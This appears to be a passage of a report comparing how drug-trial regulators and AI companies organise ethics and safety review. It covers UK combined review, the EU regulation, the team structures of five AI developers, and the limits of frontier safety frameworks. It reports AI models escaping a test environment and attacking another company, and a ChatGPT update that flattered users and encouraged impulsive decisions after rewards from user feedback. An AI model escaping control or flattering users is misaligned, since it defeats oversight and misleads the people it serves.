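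A single cycle can produce a useful before-and-after count, like the one in the example. There is less evidence about the programme as a whole. An early article, *The VA leads change toward IntegratedEthics approach*, reported many encouraging anecdotes but said it was too soon for performance measures. Bioethics Today's *Evaluating Ethics Quality*, written from inside the programme, welcomed new validated surveys and workbooks but said "much more work is needed" before hospitals routinely manage ethics this way.

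### One application in the UK

A company that wanted to test a drug in the UK used to apply separately to the country's drug regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and to a research ethics committee, and it needed approval from both. Each could ask for changes without knowing what the other wanted, so a company might rewrite its consent form for the committee and then again for the regulator.

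In 2018 the MHRA and the Health Research Authority (HRA), which runs England's ethics committees, began testing a joint process. The company submits one application, which the regulator and an ethics committee review separately but at the same time. They combine their questions into one list, and the company responds once and receives one decision. HRA's *The Combined Ways of Working pilot* (2019) explains that officials coordinate the outcome so that the requested changes are compatible. A shared list might have exposed the contradiction in Jesse Gelsinger's trial, where the FDA undid a safety condition set by a separate committee.

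The process became compulsory for new drug trials in January 2022. Officials have published many figures on its speed, but the figures don't all measure the same thing:

| Period | Reported time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the pilot, as reported in 2020 | 91 days (average) | Ethics review from start to finish |
| First year of the pilot | 42 days (mean) | Submission to authorisation |
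| Pilot up to March 2020 | 54 days (average) | The single UK decision |
| 2022 | 37 days (median) | The ethics committee's part |
| 2025 | 29 days (median) | The ethics committee's part |
| June 2025 | 41 days (average) | Trial approval |

The pilot looked impressive, but companies volunteered for it, and officials handled much of the process by hand. It also seems to have slowed as it grew. The first-year average came from just over 40 applications and the 54-day average from the first 100 approvals. If the two figures are comparable, the later 60 or so averaged about 62 days. MHRA's *One Hundred Clinical Trial Applications Authorised under the Combined Ways of Working* (2020) states that there was "no like-for-like comparison" with the old system.

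The best-known claim is that approval times fell from 91 days in 2018 to 41 days in June 2025, as reported in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Time to approve UK clinical trials has more than halved, says MHRA*. But in 2020 the MHRA gave the same 91-day figure for ethics review alone, so it may not measure the whole process. The MHRA's *UK clinical trial approval times twice as fast with AI and reforms* attributes the fall to several changes, including new software and a route that approves some lower-risk trials in 14 days. Combined review had already averaged 42 days in its first year, before most of these changes, though with far fewer applications. The UK's ethics committees completed 837 combined reviews in 2025.

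The ethics committees' own figures are more consistent from 2022 on. HRA's *Combined Review* (2026) reports that the median fell from 37 days to 29 by 2025, and was 28, 33 and 29 days in the first three months of 2026. It warns against comparing these figures with those from earlier years, because in 2022 officials changed when they stop the clock. All these medians exclude the time companies took to answer the committee's questions, so they cover only part of the wait.

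### When one reviewer falls behind

A joint decision has to wait for the slower of the two reviewers. In 2022, the first year of compulsory combined review, the MHRA lost many experienced staff. According to *Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry conference 2022*, units that run early trials were used to getting a first response from the regulator within 15 days. Two-thirds of those surveyed that year said half of their applications had waited 30 days.

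Lord O'Shaughnessy's May 2023 review for the government, *Commercial clinical trials in the UK*, found that combined review had halved approval times compared with separate applications between 2018 and 2021. It also found that backlogs at the MHRA had made approvals unreliable. A better process doesn't help much if there are too few staff to read the applications.

The HRA responded by partly undoing the coordination. It let companies go ahead with its part of the process while they waited for the rest, according to the HRA's *Making the UK one of the best places in the world* (2023). By that November, all approvals were meeting the 60-day limit again. Keeping the two staffs separate probably helped, because the ethics committees could keep working while the regulator caught up.

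### The UK rules since April 2026

Regulations that took effect on 28 April 2026 make combined review the normal legal route. The HRA's *The approvals process for applications* says a company can apply separately only in exceptional circumstances. The ethics committee still meets in full and gives its own opinion, and the MHRA still makes its own decision. A company needs both to be favourable, and can appeal if either is unfavourable.

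The limit for the whole process is now normally 107 days: 7 to check that the application is complete, 30 for the first review, 60 for the company to answer questions and 10 to assess its answers. A company that gets no questions should have its outcome within 37 days. If reviewers need outside experts, they can extend the first review by up to 90 days.

The change may be less of a step backwards from the old 60-day limit than it looks. HRA's *The way we measure and report on Combined Review is changing* (2026) points out that companies used to have unlimited time to answer the ethics committee, and the published figures left that time out. A review that officially took 50 days could have taken 150.

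The deadlines seem to be holding so far. *Faster clinical trials bring cutting-edge treatments to patients* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026) reports that every trial given combined approval in September 2026 received it within 60 days. The department also reports that the time to set up a commercial trial fell from 153 days in early 2025 to 100 a year later. Set-up includes contracts and hospital preparations as well as approval, and the later figure covers only 24 trials, all from before the new rules.

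Faster approval hasn't yet brought more patients into company trials, which also need hospitals that are ready to recruit. Capsul News' *UK Trial Approvals Get Faster as Industry Enrollment Falls* (2026) reports that enrolment has fallen for five years in a row.

### Who judges risk in the EU?

The EU went further by changing which questions each reviewer must answer. Under the old law, a country's drug regulator and an ethics committee made separate decisions on each trial. Regulation 536/2014 replaced these with one decision per country and divided the assessment into two parts.

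Suppose the company runs its heart-failure trial in Spain, Italy and Poland, with Spain leading the review. Spain drafts Part I for all three countries, and the other two comment on it. Part I covers the science and the balance of benefit and risk: whether the dose is reasonable, whether half the patients can safely take a placebo, and whether the likely benefits justify the dangers. Each country then writes its own Part II, which covers consent, payments to patients, recruitment, data protection, and whether the doctors and hospitals are suitable.

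The division saves three countries from each repeating the same scientific review. It also puts most of the subjects that people associate with ethics in Part II, which worried ethicists. The regulation requires an ethical review but says only that the ethics committee's review "may" cover Part I. Applied Clinical Trials' *Ethics under clinical trials regulation* objected that a committee could therefore approve a trial without looking at its protocol. It also reported that the letters "ethic" appear 62 times in the old law but 18 times in the new one, which is four times as long. The count is weak evidence because the new law has many pages of procedure, but the wording about Part I is a real concern.

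An Italian committee limited to Part II could make the company describe the risk of liver damage more clearly, but it could not ask whether anyone should take that risk. It would struggle even to judge the consent form, because its members can't tell whether a warning is strong enough unless they know how likely the damage is. US rules avoid this problem by requiring the IRB to judge both risk and consent.

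The regulation does give countries some protection. Italy can reject Spain's conclusion on Part I if, for example, patients would get worse treatment in the trial than they normally would in Italy, or if it has doubts about their safety. It must also refuse the trial if an ethics committee rejects it and that committee's opinion applies nationwide under Italian law. But if Italy misses its deadline to announce a decision, Spain's conclusion on Part I counts as Italy's decision.

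An ethics committee's power depends largely on national law. Applied Clinical Trials notes that the regulation lets each country choose which bodies assess a trial and how its ethics committees take part. RegASK's *Ethics Committee (EC)/ Institutional Review Board (IRB)*, a guide from a company that sells regulatory information, says that some national ethics committees review Part I. The ethicists' fear has not come true everywhere, but the same trial may get a full ethical review in one country and a narrower one in another.

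All EU drug trials have had to follow the regulation since 31 January 2025, but the dispute about the ethics committees' role continues. Riva and Petrini (2024), in *Regulation (EU) 536/2014 and the role of ethics committees*, point out that the regulation requires countries to involve ethics committees but doesn't require the committees' assessments to be binding. They think the line between a study's scientific and ethical value is very faint, and they want ethical review defined clearly but not narrowly. Companies should expect to make one submission but still have to meet each country's own requirements in Part II, according to a slide presentation, *EU regulatory framework* (2026).

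### Faster approval and safer patients

The UK figures are reasonable evidence that a country can speed up approval without weakening the ethics committee's vote. We can't tell from them how much of the speedup came from coordination, because software, staffing and rules for low-risk trials, which became lighter, also changed. The MHRA's staff shortage suggests that having enough reviewers matters at least as much as how their reviews are coordinated.

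There is much less evidence about whether patients were better protected. HRA's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* (2026) reports review times, the number of reviews and satisfaction with the service, but not whether committees caught dangerous designs more often, patients understood consent forms better or fewer patients suffered avoidable harm. Marshall (2026), in *What the UK's new clinical trials regime means for pharmacy practice*, likewise observes that early discussion of the new rules has focused on speed and competitiveness.

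This neglect began before combined review. *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?* described attempts to improve ethics review in 2016 as "rarely formally evaluated". That study was an exception because it included a comparison group, but its aim was also to reduce delays.

Delays are easier to count than injuries that better review would have prevented. An approval has a date, but someone has to investigate an injury to decide whether it was avoidable. Serious failures may also be rare. Suppose 2% of the UK's 837 yearly applications led to an avoidable serious injury, and better review halved that rate. The yearly number would fall from about 17 to 8, a difference that could be due to chance. Over two years before and two years after the change, the numbers would be about 33 and 17, which would be fairly convincing evidence of an improvement.

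Officials could also have compared the reviews themselves. From 2018 to 2021, the UK ran the combined and separate systems side by side. Companies volunteered for the pilot, so a simple comparison would have been unfair. But officials could have sent a sample of applications through both systems and asked independent experts which system found more of the serious problems.

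## How do AI developers organise ethics and safety?

An AI company can reorganise its reviewers by internal decision, and the largest ones do so often. The UK, by contrast, needed a pilot, new software and finally new legislation to change how it reviews drug trials. Google has moved teams responsible for AI ethics and safety at least three times since 2022, and OpenAI has closed three teams concerned with safety or its mission since 2024.

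Most of what outsiders know about these changes comes from leaked memos, people who have resigned and the companies' replies. These sources are fairly reliable on who reports to whom, but less so on what a team can see and whether it can stop a launch. Companies describe those powers mainly in their policy documents, and outsiders rarely learn how the powers work in practice.

### Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's best-known ethics team, which studied the harms of AI systems and published the results. Neither woman's job was to approve products. Gebru left in December 2020 after managers objected to a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google said she had resigned, but she said she had been fired. Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, also calls it a firing and links it to her criticism of the AI unit's stance on diversity,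 which Google disputed. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files outside the company. The dispute over the paper was about whether a company may decide what its own ethicists publish.

A different group, Responsible Innovation, reviewed products against the AI Principles, Google's published ethical commitments. According to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, the group stopped the release of image generators and voice software that people could have used to make deepfakes. It had this influence even though most teams could choose not to consult it, whereas privacy review was compulsory for every project. But such influence depends on executives continuing to listen, and Google has since released image generators to the public.

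In 2022, Google moved its Responsible Innovation group into the compliance unit of its global affairs division. The company said this would bring "more centralized governance" across its products, but some members feared the move would skew the group's work. Google later split the group.

In April 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible AI teams in the company's research division would join DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently joined the central trust and safety team, which was investing more in testing. Pichai said the changes would make it clearer who was accountable at each stage and improve communication between the people working on models and products.

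A year later, DeepMind had the two councils described earlier. According to Dragan and colleagues, Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the senior director of responsibility, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, led the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council.

Neither council appears among the governance forums listed in Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February. Google may have renamed them, replaced them or left them out. The list includes DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which approves model releases. Applications built on those models go through separate expert reviews. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet. It advises on long-term opportunities and risks, so it seems to have a wider remit than Legg's council and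 to be less involved in individual launches.

In August 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move its 90-person responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs. DIGITIMES dates the transfer to early September. The team tests models for weapons risks and studies how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects.

Some members objected strongly. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's account of the Journal's report, they feared they would not know which research questions to ask if they had less access to the work of Gemini's developers. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. The company replied that many of its teams work on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would help them better inform the safety of models and products.

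The staff's worry about access is hard to dismiss, because Pichai made much the same argument in 2024. If being near the model builders helped then, moving away from them should do some harm. Google could answer that a companywide position makes more sense now that Gemini is in so many of its products. It could also argue that people who test a model shouldn't report to whoever is trying to release it.

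However, the team's transfer from DeepMind to global affairs replaces one conflict of interest with another. Suppose the team finds that some lonely teenagers are becoming dependent on a chatbot, in the same month that its global affairs colleagues are telling lawmakers that chatbots need no new rules. Even without suppressing the finding, a manager might delay it by asking for another round of analysis, or suggest a narrower question next time. A DeepMind manager might do the same to protect a launch date.

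Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, gave up day-to-day control of the laboratory in August to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu would run DeepMind and report to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini's development, frontier AI research and the Gemini app. Three anonymous DeepMind engineers told Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) that the laboratory was losing some of its independence, and one called the change a "small step" in a continuing trend. Three engineers can't speak for a large laboratory, but the reporting lines fit their account.

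As a result, a team in global affairs looks for some of the most serious dangers, while a forum in DeepMind approves the model. It is unclear whether the responsibility team has a seat on that forum. If it does, the move may matter less than the team's members fear, but otherwise their findings have to go to another division before anyone can act on them, much as a monitoring board's findings have to go through a trial's sponsor.

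### OpenAI's closed teams

In 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. According to Lawfare, Leike left explicitly in protest. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

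The AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for very capable AI, closed that October when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. He left on friendlier terms. Obsolete's *End of an Era* quotes him as expecting to have more impact outside the company, where he could publish more freely, and says that OpenAI offered to support his work. Obsolete suspected that OpenAI's plans to restructure as a for-profit company influenced the timing.

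In early 2026 OpenAI also closed its Mission Alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI created the team in 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The Next Web describes the team as Superalignment's successor, but the two had different jobs. Mission Alignment's seven employees moved to other teams. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and announced his departure in July.

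When a lab closes a team, other teams sometimes continue its work. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and the company. He estimated that about 200 people worked on safety and said that other teams had taken over some of the research of the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. How much they took over is unclear.

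Kolter's list of safety groups included:

- safety systems, which builds guardrails and tests models;
- preparedness, which handles the company's framework for severe risks;
- alignment, which helps train models to act in line with human values;
- model policy, which writes the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave;
- teams that carry out investigations.

OpenAI's model policy team decides questions such as whether a chatbot should help a user write a cruel but legal message, or how frankly it should discuss suicide with an adult. These are largely ethical judgements, but Kolter counts the team as safety staff.

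### Safety moves under research

Johannes Heidecke ran OpenAI's safety systems from 2024 until July 2026, when he told staff that he was leaving. He left after Mark Chen decided to put the safety teams under Mia Glaese. In a memo to staff seen by the Wired reporter Maxwell Zeff, Chen argued that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them much more often, and therefore had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

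Chen's argument is somewhat persuasive. Suppose testing a finished model takes three weeks and the company releases a new one every two months. If safety staff first see the model three weeks before launch, they can report a serious flaw but have no time to fix it, so executives must either delay the launch or release the model with a known risk. Safety staff who follow the training from the start may notice the flaw when fixing it takes only a few days.

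The disadvantage appears when the flaw would take a long time to fix. Glaese is responsible for research as well as safety, so a month's delay may count against her own goals. If research and safety had separate heads, the two would have to argue their cases to someone more senior. Glaese previously led alignment, so she knows the safety work well, which helps. But a company can't rely on that, because the next person in the post may have spent a career making models more capable.

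A second dispute concerned the Preparedness team, which assesses whether models pose catastrophic risks and designs ways to contain them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, first repeated the report and then added an OpenAI spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up the development of better AI) all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

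The Financial Times and OpenAI both describe senior people in charge of separate dangers. The Financial Times reported that these people sit in existing teams and that the old team was disbanded. OpenAI says the team still exists, but the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* adds that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness in July, before the team's reported closure.

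Whether anyone below Jain looks at all three dangers together matters more than the name. A model might be slightly too weak to cause alarm in either hacking or biology, yet be able to break into a laboratory's computers and use what it finds there. Specialists working separately could each pass it. Jain could catch the problem, but she also runs the rest of the safety work.

### Who can stop an OpenAI launch?

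The two changes in July may not have altered who can stop a launch. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that by April 2025 OpenAI had put "all governance" of safety under its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. Under the version of the company's Preparedness Framework published that month, the group reviews the evidence on severe risks and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision. The board's safety and security committee oversees these decisions and since 2024 has had the authority to delay a release.

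On paper, OpenAI has a stronger check than a drug trial does, because its committee can delay a release, while a trial's monitoring board can only advise. It is hard to know how strong the check is in practice. Kolter has declined to say whether the committee has ever held back a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee also depends on evidence from people who now work under the head of research and safety. If they soften their findings before the committee meets, its power to delay won't help much.

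OpenAI's framework covers only severe harms, and the 2025 version no longer includes persuasion. OpenAI had previously tested whether its models were dangerously persuasive, but it moved persuasion into its rules on model behaviour and misuse. Google's progress report, by contrast, describes a new threshold for "harmful manipulation" in the company's Frontier Safety Framework, which covers models that could systematically manipulate users and cause severe harm. The same danger can therefore fall under frontier safety at one company and product rules at another. OpenAI staff worried about persuasion would have to make their case without the Safety Advisory Group's formal process.

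### OpenAI without an ethicist

Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist until she left in August 2026, largely agreed with the company that ethics has no single owner. She didn't think any one person should be a company's moral centre.

This view is reasonable, because a lone ethicist can become an excuse for everyone else to stop thinking about ethics, and one person can't review every decision at a company that releases new models every few weeks. But hiring more ethicists would also have solved that problem. With Bakalar gone, an engineer who is uneasy about a feature has no obvious specialist to ask. The model policy team might help with questions about how a model should answer, but it is a less natural place to ask whether OpenAI should keep users' conversations longer or sell advertising beside them.

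Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) describes Bakalar's exit as part of "a spate of departures" from the safety and alignment teams. David Robinson followed in October, after three and a half years at OpenAI. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 launches. He argued in The Atlantic that AI companies aren't "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next with too little time for care. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

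In *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, Robinson told Simon (2026) that the culture was broken. He did not think the problem was a missing rule. Chen's memo described the same hurry, and Chen responded by changing the reporting line. If Robinson is right, that won't be enough, because a new reporting line doesn't give people more time to test a model. Leike made a similar complaint in 2024, when the safety teams had a different structure. Robinson had seen 12 launches from the inside, but people who resign are more likely than their colleagues to think the company is going wrong, so their complaints can't show how widespread the problem is.

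### Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides ethics and safety work among several teams. Its alignment researchers study whether models might pursue unintended goals. The Safeguards team, formerly called trust and safety, sets and enforces the rules for using Claude and builds the filters that detect misuse. The Societal Impacts team studies how people use the model and how it affects them.

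Some ethics work at Anthropic takes place close to training. Amanda Askell, a philosopher, works on Claude's character, including how the model should handle moral disagreement. Kyle Fish joined the alignment group in 2024 to study model welfare, the question of whether AI systems might have experiences or interests that deserve moral concern. The company announced a research programme on the subject in April 2025. Model welfare is an unusual subject for an ethics function, which at most companies considers only what a system does to people.

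In March 2026 the company moved Societal Impacts into a new body, the Anthropic Institute, where it joined the company's economists and the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Jack Clark, a co-founder, leads the institute as head of public benefit. Like Google's responsibility team, the institute puts tests for severe dangers and research on social effects under one leader. But Anthropic set up the institute partly to tell the public what the company is learning about powerful AI, whereas Google's team joined a division that also lobbies. The two arrangements may be less different than they look, though, because Clark used to run Anthropic's policy work.

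Separate teams at Anthropic can also share tools. In 2024 the company described Clio, a system that uses Claude to group large numbers of conversations by topic and summarise them with personal details removed. Researchers can see, without opening anyone's messages, how many people ask for relationship advice, for example. The Safeguards team has used it to find coordinated abuse that was hard to spot in single conversations. For the logging proposal discussed earlier, a similar tool could reduce the number of innocent conversations that reviewers open, though the company would still have to store and process them all.

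Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company must do about severe risks as its models become more dangerous. Under the May 2025 version, staff write a report on a model's dangerous capabilities, and others inside the company comment on it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether to release the model. Before acting, they share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in Anthropic and the power to appoint a majority of the board. The policy also lets staff report suspected violations anonymously. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so some of these details may have changed.

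The Responsible Scaling Officer is a named person who must approve a dangerous model, which is rare in the industry. But Jared Kaplan, who took the post in October 2024, is also Anthropic's chief science officer, so he has the same divided responsibilities as Glaese, one level higher up. Telling the board and the trust provides some protection, although the policy doesn't require either to vote on a release.

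The policy also covers only catastrophic risks. If the Societal Impacts team found that Claude gave worse advice to people who wrote in poor English, nothing in the policy would delay the launch. The team would have to persuade the people making the product, just as a hospital ethics consultant has to persuade the doctor.

Some people who left Anthropic have also been critical. Blueprint for Free Speech mentions Mrinank Sharma, a former safety researcher there, who warned that AI was developing faster than people could control it.

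### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft and Meta have gone furthest in spreading ethics staff among product teams. Both did so around the time technology companies were laying off hundreds of thousands of people, so it is hard to tell how far they made the change on its merits and how far to save money.

Microsoft's ethics and society team advised product teams on how to apply the company's principles. It had about 30 people at its largest, and Microsoft reduced it to about seven in October 2022. In early 2023, the company closed the team as part of about 10,000 job cuts. A spokesperson told Bove that the team had played a "key role", but that Microsoft had spent several years building responsible AI work into its engineering and had hundreds of people across the company working on AI ethics.

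A leaked recording suggests another motive. In it, executives told the team that Microsoft's leaders, including chief executive Satya Nadella, were pressing everyone to put OpenAI's technology into products as fast as possible. Calls to slow down were unwelcome. Both accounts could be true, since a company may sincerely believe in embedding its ethicists and also find it convenient to have fewer people asking it to wait.

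Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. The team had around two dozen engineers and ethics researchers, and Meta told Bove that most of them had stayed at the company and now worked directly with product teams. Meta had a separate Responsible AI unit, which it began to decentralise the same year. It broke up that unit in November 2023 and moved most of the staff to work on generative AI.

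The case for embedding resembles Chen's case for moving safety into research. An ethicist who sits with the designers hears about a feature while it is still a sketch and easy to change. A central team may hear about it a week before launch, when it can do little except object. The embedded ethicist also learns how the product works, so her advice is more likely to be practical.

An ethicist who works within a product team gives up some independence, because the manager who wants a feature released by Friday may also write her performance review. She also sees only one product. If a company assigns 24 ethicists in pairs to 12 products, and four of those products encourage children to share too much about themselves, each of the four pairs may treat this as a minor flaw in their own product. A central team looking at all 12 would notice the pattern. Gene therapy researchers similarly needed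 to compare small trials to spot a shared danger.

Microsoft kept a central body, the Office of Responsible AI, that can supply some of this. The office writes companywide rules and is led by Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer. It belongs to Microsoft's legal and corporate affairs organisation, so like Google's responsibility team it is outside the divisions that build products. Product teams must refer "sensitive uses" to it, including systems that could affect someone's legal position or access to things like jobs and credit, cause physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights.

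Microsoft's list joins ethics and safety more completely than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has published about launches. Tools that might injure someone go to the same office as tools that might unfairly deny someone a loan. Microsoft also has a February 2025 framework for the most dangerous models, under which the executives in charge of AI governance decide whether to deploy them.

Meta's reviews rely more on product teams and, increasingly, on software. In 2025 it began to automate many of the reviews that check new features for privacy problems and harm to users. A product team fills in a questionnaire and can get an immediate answer. Meta said that people would still review new and complicated cases and that it would automate only low-risk decisions. This could be sensible, since human reviewers waste time on trivial changes, but it relies on an accurate description from a team that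 wants approval. Meta handles severe risks separately. Under its February 2025 frontier framework, a leadership team can approve a model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards.

### The five companies compared

All five companies have clearer rules for severe dangers than for ordinary ethical problems. An employee who thinks a model could help someone build a biological weapon can usually point to a threshold, a required test and a person or committee that must decide, while one who thinks a feature exploits lonely people mostly has to find a sympathetic manager. Microsoft's sensitive uses process is a partial exception.

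The companies also rarely let one group control all five dimensions. Google's responsibility team has a merged remit, but another division approves the models. OpenAI has combined safety with research and has no ethics specialist, while its board committee has a separate power to delay releases. The entries for Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta rely partly on policies from 2025, which may have changed since.

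| Company | Remit | Staff | Reporting line | Access to information | Stop authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Responsibility team covers weapons risks and effects on users | About 90 in that team; others in DeepMind and in trust and safety | Global affairs, since September 2026 | Team members fear losing sight of Gemini's development | DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves models |
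| OpenAI | Safety includes severe risks and model behaviour; other ethics work has no owner | About 200 in safety; no dedicated ethicist | Vice president of research and safety | Closer to model training since July 2026 | Chief executive or a delegate; a board committee can delay |
| Anthropic | Several specialist teams, including one for model welfare | Ethics and safety researchers share an institute; others work near training | Head of public benefit for the institute; other teams separate | Some shared tools, such as Clio | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, for severe risks |
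| Microsoft | Sensitive uses cover injury, rights and fairness together | Central office, with others embedded in product teams | Legal and corporate affairs for the office; product heads for the rest | Product teams must refer sensitive uses | Governance executives, for the most dangerous models |
| Meta | Severe risks separate from routine product review | Mostly embedded in product teams | Product heads | Questionnaires from product teams, many with automatic answers | A leadership team, for severe risks |

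## Which AI harms have fallen between ethics and safety teams?

The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic list the severe dangers that can hold up a model's release. Some of the best-known failures of AI products since 2024 involved dangers that were not on those lists.

### What the frameworks cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a high bar. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria:

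1. Plausible: someone can trace a path from the model's abilities to the harm.
2. Measurable: tests can show how close a model is to causing it.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the bar above.
4. Net new: nobody could have caused it in the same way, or as cheaply, with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can prevent it after a certain point.

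Three dangers pass. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover similar ground with different edges.

| Danger | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Covered | Covered |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research | Covered | In a separate legal framework |
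| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Covered | In a separate legal framework |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Covered | Covered |
| Models that undermine human control | Under research | Covered | Covered |
| Manipulation | Dropped, but in a separate legal framework since May 2026 | Covered, as "exploratory" | In a separate legal framework |
| Flattery, emotional reliance, discrimination, child safety | Handled elsewhere | Handled elsewhere | Handled elsewhere |

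None of the companies treats the harms in the last row as unimportant. Google covers them under its wider responsibility practices, and Anthropic under its usage policy and its research on social effects. Anthropic (2026) lists discrimination, child safety and elections among the subjects it studies outside the policy. The rows differ in what happens after a bad test result. OpenAI has promised not to release a model that crosses a "High" threshold for biological weapons until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. As of April 2025, it had made no such promise about a model that flatters people.

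A short list makes sense because a company that gave 50 dangers the same treatment would have little time for any of them, and missing a biological weapon could be the worst mistake it ever made. But the high bar suits sudden disasters better than harms spread thinly over many people. Suppose a chatbot with 500 million users raised their suicide rate by 5%. About 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, so a group that size would normally lose about 45,000, and the chatbot would add 2,250 a year. That many deaths would meet OpenAI's bar, but they would be scattered across the world and hard to tell from the other 45,000. The harm might also fail the "net new" test, because people could drive each other to despair long before 2021.

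### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI tracked four dangers, including persuasion, in its first framework, a draft from December 2023. Its ratings for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, were borderline medium for persuasion and low for the other three.

OpenAI took persuasion off its Preparedness Framework's list of risks in April 2025. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead address it through the Model Spec, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI made the change because, in its view, many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content, and persuasion doesn't meet the framework's criteria for severe harm.

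OpenAI didn't specify which criteria persuasion fails. The fifth is a more likely candidate than measurement, because a propaganda campaign works slowly and opponents can answer it, while OpenAI had been measuring persuasion for over a year. Google's framework mentions the "lower velocity" of harm from manipulation and the possibility of social defences, but Google kept manipulation as a category and used these points to justify lighter security for manipulative models.

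Nuclear risk also failed OpenAI's criteria, partly because much of the necessary information is classified, so OpenAI moved it to a second list of dangers that it promises to keep researching. OpenAI left persuasion off that list too, which makes the decision to exclude it look stranger. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

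Regulators have since brought manipulation back into safety assessments. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Anthropic covers manipulation in a compliance document from December 2025. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, although it still describes its older framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new document sets out levels of danger for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The company prefers to watch for manipulation after release, which is reasonable for influence operations because a test before launch can't show who will run one.

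OpenAI's persuasion decision probably had little to do with the flattering update to GPT-4o that it released nine days later. The persuasion tests measured whether a model could change people's minds, while the update's fault was agreeing with whatever they already thought. A borderline medium score hadn't stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-4o in 2024 and probably wouldn't have stopped the update in 2025. Even the 2026 definition of manipulation is about elections and public opinion, and its examples don't include a lonely user who comes to depend on a chatbot.

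### The flattering update

OpenAI adjusts its chatbot by scoring the model's answers with several "reward signals" and making the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For the April 2025 update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which can reward agreement because people tend to like it. OpenAI's review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), suggests that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Each change had looked like an improvement when staff tested it separately.

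The result was a model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It had passed through four kinds of check before launch:

- Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on launches measured flattery.
- Safety tests could block a launch. They looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users, and also covered answers to questions about subjects such as suicide.
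- Expert testers, who spend hours talking to each new model, were uneasy. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone, but none explicitly reported flattery.
- In a trial with a small number of users, the users seemed to like the new model.

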